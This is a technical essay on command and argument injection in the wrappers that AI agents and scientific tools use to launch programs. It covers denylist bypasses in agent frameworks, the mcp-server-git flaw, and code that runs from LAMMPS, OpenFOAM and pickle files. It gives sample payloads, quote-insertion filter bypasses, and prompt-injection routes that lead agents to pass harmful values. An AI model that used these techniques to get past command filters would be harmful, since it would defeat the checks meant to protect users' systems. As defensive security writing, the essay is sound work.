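By mid-November 2026, 518 recorded vulnerabilities referred to MITRE's entry, many of them unrelated to shells. OpenMage, an online shop system, had a list of forbidden file types that omitted several types a server might run as code. In SQLBot, where a language model writes database queries, the developers stored a list of dangerous functions under the name `postgresql`, but the program looked for it under `pg` and so never applied it.

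### Filters as a second layer

An incomplete filter may still be useful alongside other defences. AG2's *ShellExecutor*, the documentation of a shell tool in the agent framework ag2, presents command filtering as one of several layers of security, together with limits on the working directory, the permitted programs and the file paths. A filter is easy to add, and it can block a plainly written command to delete the wrong directory. It can also give people time to install a patch, as the header filters did after Shellshock.

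An extra layer of validation adds more protection if it fails for different reasons than the other layers. In March 2026 CERT/CC reported a flaw in MS-Agent, a framework whose shell tool checked commands against a denylist of text patterns. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent submit a command that got past the list. According to SecurityWeek, MS-Agent put each command through six layers of validation before running it, and the researcher Itamar Yochpaz found ways around them. All six checked the command before the shell interpreted it, so a mismatch between how the filters and the shell processed the command could defeat several layers at once.

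SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI found the same weakness in ten of eleven popular open-source agents. Paganini (2026) describes the weakness in *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents*: "The filter checks what the command looks like. Bash runs what the command means." For example, a filter that searches for a program's name won't find it if someone puts quotation marks in the middle, but Bash removes the quotation marks after parsing the command and still runs the program.

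These agents let the model write whole commands, so their filters have to detect harmful commands of any form, including ones that use a common utility such as `find` with a destructive option. This is harder than filtering in phf, which had to stop an inserted value from being read as shell syntax. Some agents split the command into words before checking it, which gave better protection but still missed certain command substitutions and combinations of options. Only Continue, a coding agent that evaluates commands in several stages, blocked every bypass that Adversa tried.

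A filter that parses the command properly is better than one that searches its text, and either can add protection when the main defence doesn't depend on reading the command correctly. One such defence is a sandbox, which uses operating-system limits to restrict the files, network and programs a process can reach. AG2's *Sandbox Shell Tool* lets a developer choose where commands run, such as in a container or on the local machine, and separately set which commands the agent may use. If commands run in a container, a gap in the command policy exposes whatever the container can reach. If they run on the local machine, the policy may be the only barrier.

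### The newline in 2026

In July 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) and the FBI asked manufacturers to deal with command injection as a class of defect, after attackers had recently used such flaws to run code on network devices without logging in. The agencies urged chief executives and other business leaders to have their technical leaders analyse past cases and plan how to eliminate the defect in future. They said manufacturers could long have prevented these flaws by keeping user input clearly separate from the command, which is close to what the phf advisory had recommended in 1996.

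On 5 November 2026, almost thirty-one years after Myers's message, a public record described a flaw in ag2. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-113663* (2026) explains that the filter in the ShellAdapter component failed to block newline and carriage-return characters, so an attacker could add commands. The record classifies the flaw as both command injection and an incomplete denylist, and rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. Version 1.1.1 fixes it, and OffSeq found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

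An earlier proposal for another part of ag2 shows how easily this happens. The framework's read-only mode was meant to limit an agent to a list of harmless commands, but it compared only the beginning of each command with the list and then ran the whole line in a shell. In April 2026, Ricardo-M-L (2026), an outside contributor, noticed the flaw and proposed rejecting any command that contained `>`, `|`, `;`, `&&`, `||` or a backquote. The proposed filter did not reject newlines or `$(`. The contributor had written the change with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. All 23 automated checks passed, and the tests ran every changed line of code, but none of the tests described in the proposal used a command containing a newline.

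Network-AI, a system for coordinating several agents, had a similar flaw even though it used an allowlist. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54051* (2026) describes how a user could permit `git *`, meaning the version-control program `git` with any arguments. The asterisk matched any text that followed, including a semicolon and a second command, and Network-AI then passed the whole line to a shell. The developers fixed this in version 5.9.1 by splitting the command into a program name and arguments and launching the program without a shell, rather than by forbidding semicolons. A semicolon in an argument now reaches `git` as ordinary text.

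## Argument injection without a shell

The usual advice against command injection is to launch programs directly, with an argument vector and no shell. In *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)*, Isidoro Román (2026) describes a network-security system that starts the Linux firewall program `iptables` this way. Román argues that direct launch turns command injection "from a policy constraint into a physical impossibility". Without a shell, a semicolon cannot start a second command, even if a filter fails to remove it.

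This is correct for command injection as CWE-78 defines it. In the vector version of `align_reads`, the label `run1; date` reaches `demoalign` as one string, as does a label with characters the wrapper's author didn't consider.

But `demoalign` still has to interpret each string. In argument injection (CWE-88), a program reads a supplied value as an option or another instruction, with or without a shell. Isidoro Román partly addresses this by also checking names against an allowlist, and concedes that neither measure is enough alone. The paper reports about 2.6 million automated test runs of its launching function without a crash. This is weak evidence against argument injection, because a program that follows an unintended option usually finishes normally.

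### How a program reads its arguments

In the conventions published by The Open Group (2013), an option is a string that begins with a hyphen and selects some behaviour. Its value, if it takes one, is an option-argument. The remaining strings are operands, often file names. In `demoalign --label liver7 ref.fa day3.fq`, the option is `--label`, its option-argument is `liver7`, and the two file names are operands. The operating system doesn't mark which string is which, so the program has to tell them apart by spelling and position.

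Suppose a researcher labels a sample `-80C` because it came from a freezer at that temperature. The wrapper passes `--label` and `-80C` as separate strings, and the result depends on how the author of `demoalign` wrote its parser:

| How `demoalign` treats `--label` | Result for `--label`, `-80C` |
|---|---|
| Requires a value and always takes the next string | The label is `-80C` |
| Requires a value, but treats a string like `-80C` as an option | Error: the label is missing |
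| Accepts an optional value, but only in the same string | `demoalign` looks for options named `-8`, `-0` and `-C` |

The Open Group's conventions prescribe the first behaviour for required values and the third for optional ones. Python's `argparse` library, which many scientific tools use, behaves as in the second row.

A label of `-h` can do more harm than an error, which is at least visible. If `demoalign` behaves as in the third row and `-h` is its help option, the program prints its help text and reports success, and the wrapper saves that text in `aligned.sam` as if it were an alignment.

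The wrapper can avoid all this by attaching the value to the option, as in `--label=-80C`. The value is then part of the same string as the option, so the program won't parse it as a separate option. The GNU C Library's *Argument Syntax* documents this form for long options, which start with two hyphens.

### The end-of-options marker

Operands have no option to attach to, so if a user asks the agent to align a file of reads named `-h`, `demoalign` may again print its help text. Putting the file name last doesn't prevent this, because the GNU C Library's parsing functions normally reorder the arguments so that options work even after operands.

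The Open Group's tenth guideline provides a marker, `--`, for the end of the options. A program that follows the guideline treats every later string as an operand, even if it begins with a hyphen. The wrapper would then launch this vector:

```python
["demoalign", f"--label={label}", "--", reference, reads]
```

The `--` marker has to be in the right place. If the wrapper passed `--label` and its value as separate arguments and put `--` between them, a parser that always takes the next string as the option's value would set the label to `--`.

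Programs also have to support the `--` marker. Standard Unix utilities that claim conformance must do so, except `echo` and `test`, as Bash Hackers Wiki's *End of Options* points out. Scientific programs need not support it. A wrapper's author can check by passing `--` followed by `-h` and seeing whether the help text appears. For file names, a `./` prefix works without support from the program, because `./-h` refers to the same file as `-h` but doesn't begin with a hyphen.

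Git uses `--` to separate revisions (saved versions of a project) from file paths, so its developers added a second marker, `--end-of-options`, in November 2019. The essay *end of options* (2026) reports that the marker spread slowly and that `git checkout` and `git reset` rejected it until February 2024. Of nineteen package managers checked for the essay in July 2026, seventeen run the `git` program by default, and only Go's uses the new marker. Go's developers began using it in January 2026 to fix a vulnerability. Composer, a package manager for PHP, supports versions of Git that are older than the marker, so its developers made it reject branch names that start with a hyphen.

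Rejecting a leading hyphen works with any version of a program, but an allowlist of characters can easily let one through. MITRE's *CWE-88* describes a Perl script that accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens in a file name before passing it to `ls`. The value `-aR` passes this check, and `ls` lists the whole directory and everything below it. MITRE suggests using Perl's own functions instead of `ls`, adding `--`, or requiring the name to start with a letter or digit.

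Isidoro Román's allowlist has the same gap, since it permits a hyphen in any position. This may be harmless there, because the name follows an `iptables` option that takes a value. If a developer copied the check into a wrapper for another program, it could allow argument injection where that program reads the name as an option.

MITRE also recommends passing arguments separately and rates this measure as highly effective. It stops a value with spaces from becoming several arguments, but it can't stop `-aR`, which is already a single argument.

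### What the program can be made to do

The damage depends on what the program's options can do. In August 2017, developers of four version-control systems disclosed related flaws on the same day. According to *end of options*, each system passed the host name from a web address to `ssh`, the standard program for logging in to another computer. `ssh` interpreted a host name that began with a hyphen as an option, and it has an option that runs a command. Subversion's developers added `--` before the host name. Git's and Mercurial's developers checked the host name's format instead, partly because some versions of `ssh` don't support `--`.

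OX found in Flowise that a list of permitted programs doesn't prevent argument injection. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that some programs on an agent's permitted list could start other programs.

An operand can be dangerous even if it doesn't start with a hyphen. The program `uniq` removes adjacent repeated lines from a text file. The Open Group's *uniq* specifies that the first operand is the input file and the second is the output file. A developer who assumes that `uniq` only reads files might let an agent pass it several, as `sort` and `cat` allow. Given `monday.txt` and `tuesday.txt`, `uniq` would then replace the contents of `tuesday.txt` with the lines of `monday.txt`, minus adjacent repeats. Both values are ordinary file names, so a check for hyphens accepts them, and `--` would only mark them as operands,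 which they already are. The wrapper has to accept exactly one file.

A single hyphen is an operand too, and it makes `uniq` read from standard input. In an MCP server that uses stdio, standard input carries the client's messages. If `uniq` inherits that input, it may consume messages meant for the server or wait indefinitely for more. The wrapper can avoid this by giving `uniq` an empty standard input.

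### The Git server flaw

Anthropic maintains `mcp-server-git`, the reference server through which agents use Git. One of its tools, `git_diff`, compares the project's current files with another revision. The security company Cyata published the original function in *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```python
def git_diff(repo, target: str, context_lines: int = 3):
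    return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

The last line uses GitPython, a library that launches `git` with an argument vector. The function declares `context_lines`, the number of unchanged lines to show around each change, as an integer and puts it in the same argument as its option. It declares `target` as `str`, which permits any text, and passes it as a separate argument.

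If the target is `main`, the name of a branch, `git` receives `diff`, `--unified=3` and `main`, and compares the files with that branch. If the target is `--output=diff.txt`, the following happens:

1. The value passes the tool schema, because it is a string.
2. GitPython passes it to `git` unchanged, as one argument.
3. `git` reads it as the option that sends the comparison to a file.
4. With no revision left to compare against, `git` looks for changes that the user has not yet staged for the next commit.
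5. `git` writes the result to `diff.txt`, replacing anything already there.

Cyata notes that the comparison is empty in most cases, so the file usually ends up empty. The caller could choose a path outside the project, so any file that the server's process could write to was at risk. The official record, CVE-2025-68144 (CVE Program, 2025), lists the same weakness in `git_checkout`, the tool for switching branches.

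Prompt injection in a project's documentation or a bug report could lead an agent to supply the value. The value never changed the structure of a shell command, so preventing command injection would not have helped.

The developers fixed the flaw with two checks, which Glama's *git_diff* reproduces from the repaired source. This is a slightly shortened version:

```python
if target.startswith("-"):
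    raise BadName(f"Invalid target: '{target}'")
repo.rev_parse(target)
return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

The first check rejects any target that starts with a hyphen. The second, `rev_parse`, looks the target up in the project and raises an error unless it refers to a real revision. The second check alone would normally reject `--output=diff.txt`, since few projects have a revision with that name. But according to a comment in the source, someone could create one, for example by manipulating the project's files.

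The server itself offered another way to do so, because its `git_create_branch` tool accepted branch names with a leading hyphen. In January 2026 olaservo (2026), a member of the MCP project, noticed this and proposed rejecting such names. olaservo closed the proposal the same day, after another contributor suggested a different approach to a separate flaw that the proposal also addressed.

The lookup catches mistakes that the hyphen check misses. If an agent supplies `notes.txt`, `git` could read it as a file path and show that file's unstaged changes instead of comparing revisions. With the lookup, the agent gets an error unless a revision has that name.

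Adding `--` would not have fixed `git_diff`. According to Git's manual, the marker goes between the revision and the file paths. If the server put `--` before the target, `git` would read every target as a path. If the server put it after the target, `git` could still read the target as an option.

The repaired server also marks `git_diff` as read-only in the metadata it sends to clients, a label that would have been wrong for the original code. The label records the author's intention, so a client that uses it to decide which calls need a person's approval also depends on the wrapper's checks.

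Cyata reported the flaw to Anthropic on 6 July 2025, and the developers committed the fix on 17 December. The CVE Program rates the flaw's severity 6.3 out of 10 and lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), updated three days later, corrects the version to 2025.12.18 and gives a score of 7.1 under an older scoring system.

Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, told The Hacker News that this server was "the one developers are expected to copy." Other servers have had the same problem. OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026) recorded it on 4 September 2026 in `git-mcp-server`, where three tools did not check for leading hyphens and could write files outside the project.

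An earlier version of `git-mcp-server` pasted values into shell commands. Miggo, a security company, reproduces code from that version that already put `--` before the file names in a `git add` command. The marker could stop `git` from reading a file name as an option, but it had no effect on the shell, which parsed the line first.

### PHPMailer and the valid address

PHPMailer, a widely used library for sending e-mail from PHP websites, had an argument injection flaw in 2016 that did involve a shell. Its developers describe the cause in *About the CVE 2016 10033 and CVE 2016 10045 vulnerabilities*. Many websites had a contact form that used the visitor's address as the sender. PHPMailer put `-f`, the option for a sender's address, before the visitor's address and passed the result to PHP's `mail` function, which added it to a command line for `sendmail`, the program that delivers the message.

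PHPMailer validated every address first, but MITRE notes that a well-formed e-mail address can contain spaces. The shell could split such an address into several arguments, which `sendmail` read as additional options. PHP escaped the characters that would have started a second command, but Florian observed on a security mailing list that December that this escaping "doesn't prevent you from passing arbitrary arguments."

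The developers' first repair applied `escapeshellarg`, a PHP function that quotes a value as a single argument. But `mail` then applied `escapeshellcmd` to the finished command, which altered that quoting, and a suitably written address could again escape the quotes. This second vulnerability was CVE-2016-10045. The developers eventually restricted the sender's address so severely that PHPMailer rejected some valid addresses.

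They considered this a workaround and thought PHP should accept the additional arguments as a list or, preferably, start `sendmail` without a shell. Either change would have kept `-f` and the address together as one argument, even if the address contained spaces.

Launching the program directly, without a shell, would have prevented the PHPMailer flaw, because the attacker needed the shell to split one value into several arguments. It did not prevent the flaw in `mcp-server-git`, where `git_diff` passed the whole value as a single argument that `git` read as an option. The server can, however, validate a revision name by checking that it exists in the project. PHPMailer could only check that an address was well formed, and a well-formed address can still be unsafe in a command.

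### Second parsing

A wrapper can build a correct argument vector, but later software can still lose the boundaries between the arguments by joining them into text and parsing it again. This can reintroduce command injection even though the wrapper never invoked a shell.

On Windows, injection can happen while the program is starting. The documentation for Rust, a programming language, stated that its `Command` interface would pass arguments unchanged and that no shell would evaluate them. But Windows passes the arguments as a single string, which the new program has to split. Albini (2024) explains in *CVE-2024-24576* that most programs follow similar rules for this, but `cmd.exe`, which runs batch files, has its own. Rust's library escaped arguments for `cmd.exe` but missed some cases, so an argument to a batch file could run a command.

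Rust's developers couldn't find an escaping method that was correct for every argument, so they improved the existing one and made the library return an error when it can't pass an argument safely. The library applied these rules only if the program's name ended in `.bat` or `.cmd`. Windows ignores trailing spaces and full stops in file names, so adding them to a batch file's name bypassed the check. Albini announced a second fix that September in *Security advisory for the standard library (CVE-2024-43402)*. The flaw matters to wrapper authors because they may not know that a tool's launcher on Windows is a batch file.

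On Linux, `ssh` causes a similar problem. Scientists often use it to run programs on a larger computer, and a wrapper might launch this vector to do so:

```python
["ssh", "cluster", "demoalign", "--label", label, reference, reads]
```

No shell runs on the local computer, but `ssh` joins the arguments with spaces before sending them to the server, according to OpenBSD's manual. The server normally passes the resulting line to the user's shell. If the label is `run1; date`, that shell splits the line into two commands, as in the pasted version of `align_reads`. The label `liver 7` also becomes two arguments again.

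The wrapper therefore has to quote the values for the remote shell. Python's `shlex.join` quotes each string in a list and joins the results:

```python
remote = shlex.join(["demoalign", f"--label={label}", "--",
                     reference, reads])
subprocess.run(["ssh", "cluster", remote], stdout=output)
```

This is correct only if the remote computer uses a Unix shell with compatible quoting rules. The host name is fixed in the code, so a caller can't turn it into an option for `ssh`.

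Shared research computers usually use a job scheduler, which queues work until a machine is free. Slurm, a common scheduler, accepts jobs through the `sbatch` program. Its `--wrap` option takes a command as one string and, according to documentation from the computing centre CSUC, places it in a simple `sh` script. GHPC's *Running a single command in cluster* recommends the option for users who don't want to write a full job script, and gives the example `--wrap="sas hello.sas"`.

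This is convenient and safe for a person typing a fixed command. A wrapper that pastes a label into the string creates a command injection that takes effect only when the job starts, perhaps hours later and on another machine. The wrapper may have launched `sbatch` with a valid argument vector, and a log of that launch would show no shell.

A safer method is to write the job script once and pass the values to it as arguments. The wrapper launches `["sbatch", "align.sh", label, reference, reads]`, and `align.sh` contains:

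```sh
#!/bin/sh
demoalign --label="$1" -- "$2" "$3" > aligned.sam
```

`$1`, `$2` and `$3` stand for the three values and behave like the quoted `"$SAMPLE"`, so a semicolon or space in the label causes no trouble.

These steps can also follow one another, as when a wrapper on a laptop uses `ssh` to run `sbatch --wrap` on a cluster. One shell parses the line when it arrives, and another parses the wrapped command when the job starts. The first shell removes the label's quotation marks, so a label quoted only once reaches the second shell unquoted. The wrapper would have to quote the inner command, insert it into the outer one and quote that as well. If a job script is already on the cluster, the wrapper only has to quote for the first shell.

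Second parsing can happen without a shell. Isidoro Román describes the same weakness in text that one program writes for another to read as instructions, such as the lines that `ipset`, a program for managing lists of network addresses, can load from a file. A line break in a value may start a new instruction there, as it started a new command in phf. In the paper's tests, `ipset` 7.17 stopped at a harmful input that 7.19 accepted. A developer testing with the older version could therefore conclude that a wrapper was safe while users with the newer one were exposed. Román recommends checking each value against an allowlist before writing the line, and testing the check with harmful input and the real parser.

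## Input files and parameters that contain commands

Many scientific programs take their instructions from text files, as `ipset` can. Some of these files, and some parameters, are written in a language that can start other programs. The part of the program that reads such a language is an embedded interpreter. A value can therefore run commands even when the wrapper builds a correct argument vector and the program reads every option as intended.

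The Unix text tools awk and sed are small examples. Each takes a short program as an argument and applies it to every line of a file. In SAM, the text version of the BAM format, the fifth column scores how confidently the aligner placed a read. A wrapper might select the reliable reads by launching this vector:

```python
["awk", f"$5 >= {cutoff}", "aligned.sam"]
```

If the cutoff is `30`, awk prints the lines that score at least 30. If it is `30; system("date")`, awk also runs `date` once for every line, because awk's `system` function hands a string to a shell. Declaring the cutoff as an integer prevents this. So does fixing the awk program and passing the cutoff as data:

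```python
["awk", "-v", f"min={cutoff}", "$5 >= min", "aligned.sam"]
```

Neither repair works for a wrapper that accepts the whole awk program as a parameter. The same is true of sed, since GNU sed's `e` command runs other programs.

### The LAMMPS shell command

LAMMPS simulates the motion of atoms and molecules. A simulation needs too many settings for a command line, so users write them in an input script. The documentation of aiida-shell, a tool for running command-line programs in scientific workflows, gives the most basic way to start LAMMPS as `lmp -in input.file`. A wrapper can fix the first two strings and check that the third names a file in the user's project. These checks don't limit what the script does. It might end like this:

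```
velocity all create 1.44 87287
fix      1 all nve
run      100
shell    date
```

The first three lines give the atoms random velocities for a chosen temperature, select a method for calculating their motion and run 100 steps. The last line runs `date`.

According to the *shell command* page of the LAMMPS manual, the program handles six simple operations itself, such as creating a directory or renaming a file. It passes anything else as a single string to `system`, a C function that runs the string in a shell. The built-in operations can also do damage. The LAMMPS version of `rmdir` deletes a directory and its contents, while the ordinary Unix program deletes only empty directories.

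The command has good scientific uses. A script can move files out of the way before the next stage of a simulation, run a program that prepares data, or process the results. LAMMPS also replaces variables in the line with their values before running it, so a script can pass a file name or step number to another program.

This replacement can cause command injection even if the wrapper's author wrote the script. Suppose a fixed script ends with `shell my_post_process ${label}`, and the wrapper sets `label` through LAMMPS's `-var` option. The label `run1; date` reaches LAMMPS as one string, but LAMMPS then inserts it into the command line it passes to a shell, which runs `date`.

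Agents already write these scripts. skills.sh (2026), a directory of add-on instructions for agents, published an automated audit of one add-on that creates LAMMPS input files from outside data and runs them through Bash. The audit rated the risk as high and noted that the add-on encourages the agent to search the literature for parameter files. An automated audit is weak evidence that an attack works, but the attack it describes would need only LAMMPS's documented `shell` command.

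### Code in an OpenFOAM case

OpenFOAM simulates the flow of liquids and gases. The OpenFOAM Foundation and a company called OpenCFD publish separate versions of it. A user describes each simulation, called a case, in a directory of text files, where most entries are a keyword and a value. Since version 2.0.0, as OpenFOAM Foundation's *OpenFOAM 2.0.0* announced, C++ code in any input file can calculate a value. For example, a case might calculate a point on the wall of a pipe:

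```
radius     0.5;
halfAngle  45;
y          #calc "$radius*sin(degToRad($halfAngle))";
```

CFD Direct's *What are the syntax rules for OpenFOAM files?*, from the user guide for the Foundation's version, recommends `#calc` for simple calculations and `#codeStream` for longer ones, such as finding a box's moment of inertia from its mass and dimensions. When OpenFOAM reads a `#codeStream` entry, it does the following:

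1. It replaces the variables in the code with their values.
2. It compiles the code.
3. It loads and runs the result.
4. It uses the output as the value of the entry.

The code in an OpenFOAM case entry can be any C++, including a call to `system`. It runs when OpenFOAM reads the entry, which may be before the simulation starts. A wrapper that inspects an untrusted case with OpenFOAM's own file reader may therefore run the code, unless it configures the file reader not to expand such entries.

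A case can also start programs without any C++, through a component named `systemCall`. The user lists commands to run at each time step, whenever OpenFOAM writes results, or at the end of the run. OpenFOAMWiki's *Tip Function Object systemCall* suggests using it to exchange data with a separate program that calculates how a solid bends under the flow.

One setting, `allowSystemOperations`, governs both features. CFD Direct's *Where are the global settings for OpenFOAM?* shows that it is on by default in version 14. However, the error message that appears when it is off, found in OpenFOAM Foundation's *systemCall.C* (the component's source file), describes system calls as "not enabled by default because of security issues". The message in OpenCFD's *systemCall.C* says only that they "may have been disabled". A wrapper's author should therefore check the setting itself.

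Turning off `allowSystemOperations` in the main settings file may not turn it off for every case. CFD Direct explains that a case can include its own settings file, `configDict`, which overrides the main one for that simulation, but doesn't say whether this applies to `allowSystemOperations`. The wrapper's author can test this with a harmless case that tries to turn the setting back on, or reject any case that contains a `configDict` file.

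### Files that run code when a program opens them

Some data formats contain instructions even though users think of them as stored results. Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects, such as a trained statistical model. A pickle file is a series of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call a function with arguments from the file. Python runs these steps while loading the file, so a wrapper that checks the object's type after loading can't prevent those calls.

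R, a language for statistics, had a similar problem until version 4.4.0, released in 2024. Its RDS and RData files could contain a promise, which is an expression that R evaluates when a program first uses its value. That version and later ones reject promises in these files, but a saved file can still contain functions, which run if a program calls them.

Galaxy IUC's *Tool Security Checklist* warns people who wrap programs for Galaxy about pickle, RData, RDS and some machine-learning checkpoints (saved model states). It advises them to look for a loading mode that accepts only data, or to choose a format that can't hold executable objects. NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, has such a mode. By default, its `load` function accepts arrays of numbers but rejects arrays of arbitrary Python objects, because it would need pickle to rebuild them. This restriction doesn't matter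 for most measurements, but a fitted model may not have a data-only format that preserves it completely.

Other files have run commands even though their formats weren't meant to allow it. ImageMagick, a set of programs for converting and editing pictures, relies on outside programs called delegates for some formats. It keeps a command template for each delegate, fills in values such as file names and runs the result with `system`. For example, a drawing file can refer to another picture by its web address, and ImageMagick puts that address into a command for a download program. In May 2016, a flaw in this process became public as CVE-2016-3714. Red Hat's *ImageTragick* (2016) and CERT/CC report that ImageMagick didn't filter one of these values well enough, so text inside a picture file could add shell commands.

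A website could launch ImageMagick directly, with an argument vector and a file name it chose, and still be vulnerable, because the harmful text was in the image's contents and ImageMagick itself called the shell.

ExifTool, which reads the descriptive data stored in photographs and documents, had a comparable flaw that did not involve a shell. It is written in Perl and used Perl's `eval` function to interpret quoted text in DjVu files, a format for scanned documents, after trying to make the text harmless. To find where the text ended, it checked whether a backslash came immediately before a quotation mark, which would make the mark part of the text. Jakub Wilk (2021) pointed out on a security mailing list that this check relied on `$`, which also matches just before a final line break, the same mistake as in the Python allowlist. ExifTool could therefore mistake the closing quotation mark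 for part of the text, and `eval` would run what came after it as Perl code.

CIRCL's *CVE-2021-22204* (2021) lists ExifTool versions from 7.44 up to but not including 12.24 as affected and reports that attackers have exploited the flaw. A wrapper that used ExifTool only to read a photograph's date could have triggered it.

In the manual of GROMACS, another molecular simulation program, the developers say they can't guarantee that a malformed input file won't crash the program in a way that runs code. They advise users to treat run input files from outside sources as they would executable files from the same sources.

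### Injection or too much authority

Security researchers and software maintainers have disagreed about whether OpenFOAM's code entries are a flaw. Cisco Talos' *OpenCFD OpenFOAM Code Stream directive arbitrary code execution vulnerability* (February 2026) classified `#codeStream` as a code injection vulnerability and rated its severity 7.8 out of 10. Cisco Talos objected that the feature is on by default, even when the setting is missing from the settings file, and that OpenFOAM doesn't warn users that a case can run arbitrary code. Someone who downloads a case to study the airflow around a wing may not expect it to run code unrelated to the simulation.

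Under Ray and Ligatti's definition, C++ in an OpenFOAM case from an untrusted source counts as an injection, even though OpenFOAM's developers meant to allow C++ there.

The opposing view is that no injection has occurred, because OpenFOAM's manual documents the feature and the C++ appears where the language expects it. Under Su and Wassermann's definition, a wrapper's author who accepts a complete case has permitted everything the language can express. On this view, a wrapper such as `run_case(directory)` is at fault if its author presents it as a limited tool, because it gives the caller almost as much authority as `run_command`. Bonaccorso (2026), in *Bug#1128475*, reported the issue to the maintainers of Debian's OpenFOAM package but wasn't sure that anything could be done beyond documenting the setting more prominently.

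The better description depends on what the wrapper's author meant the caller to write. If a LAMMPS wrapper takes a temperature and pastes it into a script, a value with a line break and a `shell` line is an injection under both definitions, and checking that the value is a number fixes the problem. If the wrapper takes the whole script, the same line is a permitted statement in a language that the author chose to accept. Quoting can't fix that, so the author has to remove the command, restrict the language or limit what the process can do. ImageMagick's and ExifTool's developers didn't mean to accept commands from a picture or a scanned document, so injection is the right word for those flaws.

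A person who approves an agent's calls may see the file name `melt.in` in the approval window but not the `shell` line inside the file. If the tool's description states that its input scripts can run any program, that person at least knows to open the file.

It can also be unclear what would count as a fix. In a later summary, Cisco Talos reported that the vendor had patched the OpenFOAM vulnerability, while Debian's *CVE-2025-61982* still listed as vulnerable Debian's packages, which are built from a much older version. The OpenFOAM Foundation, which publishes its own version, has continued to develop the feature that allows code in input files. Its *OpenFOAM 14 Released* announced several new directives for this, including `#stream` and `#codeDict`.

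### Controls and their scientific cost

A wrapper's author can disable the feature, write the input file from typed fields, restrict the permitted statements or contain the process. These controls cost different things in the two simulation programs:

| Control | Cost in LAMMPS | Cost in OpenFOAM |
|---|---|---|
| Disable commands and code | No outside programs between stages of a run | No inline calculations, custom C++ conditions or links to outside solvers |
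| Write the file from typed fields | No simulations outside the template | No shapes or physical models outside the template |
| Permit only listed statements | No unusual methods until someone reviews them | No existing cases that use unlisted entries |
| Contain the process | No access to outside data or programs unless the author provides it | The same, and the container needs a compiler if code entries stay enabled |

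Disabling the feature is simplest when the program has a setting for it. In OpenFOAM, that setting also turns off `#calc`, so even a tutorial case for pipe flow that uses `#calc` to find the corners of its mesh would fail. A wrapper can replace some uses of `#calc` by doing the arithmetic itself and writing plain numbers into the case. The LAMMPS manual's page on `shell` describes no comparable setting, so a wrapper's author may have to maintain a modified copy of the program.

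In 2016, Red Hat's *CVE-2016-3714* suggested that ImageMagick users edit a policy file to disable twelve named formats and commands, including those for vector drawings, text labels and pictures fetched from web addresses. This would hardly have affected a laboratory that only converted microscope images, but one that used the disabled text feature to label its figures would have needed another method.

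Writing the file from typed fields lets the caller choose values but not statements. For a simulation of a melting crystal, a LAMMPS wrapper might contain this:

```python
def run_melt(temperature: float, steps: int):
    if not (0 < temperature < 10 and 0 < steps <= 100_000):
        raise ValueError("temperature or steps out of range")
    script = TEMPLATE.format(t=float(temperature), n=int(steps))
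```

Python doesn't enforce the declared types, but comparing text with a number raises an error, and the conversions ensure that only numbers enter the script. Under Galaxy's checklist, authors should keep users' values out of generated code, but numbers are a defensible exception because they can't contain a LAMMPS statement. A free-text label can, so the wrapper should store it in a separate file that LAMMPS never reads. The main drawback is that a scientist who wants to change how the atoms interact needs a new template.

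Restricting the permitted statements keeps more of the language but requires an accurate parser. A checker that rejects LAMMPS lines beginning with `shell` will miss some shell commands, because LAMMPS replaces variables before it identifies the command, and a variable can hold the word `shell`. Other LAMMPS statements can run Python code or read further script files. In OpenFOAM, a search for `#codeStream` would miss `systemCall` and `codedFixedValue`, which lets users write a boundary condition in C++. A list of forbidden directives written for version 13 would miss `#stream` and `#codeDict` in version 14. An allowlist would reject the new directives until its author had reviewed them.

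GNU awk and GNU sed have a restricted mode, enabled with `--sandbox`. In awk, it disables `system` and prevents scripts from reading or writing additional files. In sed, it rejects commands that run programs or read or write files. Scripts can still select columns or replace text, but they cannot split a table into several output files.

Sandboxing the process is the only one of these controls that leaves the whole language available. A sandbox can limit LAMMPS or OpenFOAM to one working directory, with no access to the network or other users' data. Setting one up is harder for large simulations, which may need to exchange data among many machines. Containers also often run programs as the administrator, which makes OpenCFD's `systemCall` stop with an error, so a legitimate OpenFOAM case may work on a researcher's computer but fail in the container.

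Galaxy IUC describes a container as a way to limit damage, not as proof that a file is safe to load. Inside the container, a command in an OpenFOAM case still has the same access to the output files as the simulation, so it could change the pressures that OpenFOAM has just written.

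## The language model as the caller

An agent's wrapper receives text written by a language model, whereas the script behind a 1990s web form received text typed by a visitor. Before writing that text, the model may have read the user's request, the tool descriptions, several documents and the output of earlier tools, all as one long input.

The value a model passes to a tool may differ from the text it came from, because the model can correct, shorten or invent text, and the same request can produce different values at different times. A `tools/call` message contains only the tool's name and the values. The wrapper receives a value such as `liver 7` with no record of whether it came from the user, a spreadsheet or a guess, so it has to check every value in the same way.

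### Where a dangerous value comes from

The user may type the value. This is rarely an attack when the tool runs on the user's own computer, as with the launch settings for MCP servers, but it can be one if a laboratory offers `align_reads` to strangers through a public chat page.

The value may also come from a document. A dataset often includes a text file describing it, and a prompt injection in that file can lead the agent to supply a label the user never requested. Many agents also load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tests how safely agents behave when an attacker has shaped a skill's instructions or the files around it.

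*BioSkillSafety* applies this idea to bioinformatics. It ran one trial for each combination of 13 attack cases, 11 models and three collections of skills, for a total of 429. All three collections had consistent weaknesses, and safety varied considerably with the model. One trial per combination isn't enough to distinguish a model's usual behaviour from chance. The cases also range from genomics to communication with outside services, so the benchmark doesn't measure command injection specifically.

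A file name or dataset label can be dangerous without misleading the model. On Linux, a file name may contain any character except a slash or a null byte, so semicolons and line breaks are allowed. If a user asks the agent to align every sample in a spreadsheet and one sample is called `run1; date`, a model that copies the name exactly has done what the user wanted. The name contains no instructions aimed at the model, so a detector that looks for them should not flag it. But in the pasted version of `align_reads`, the shell would still run `date`.

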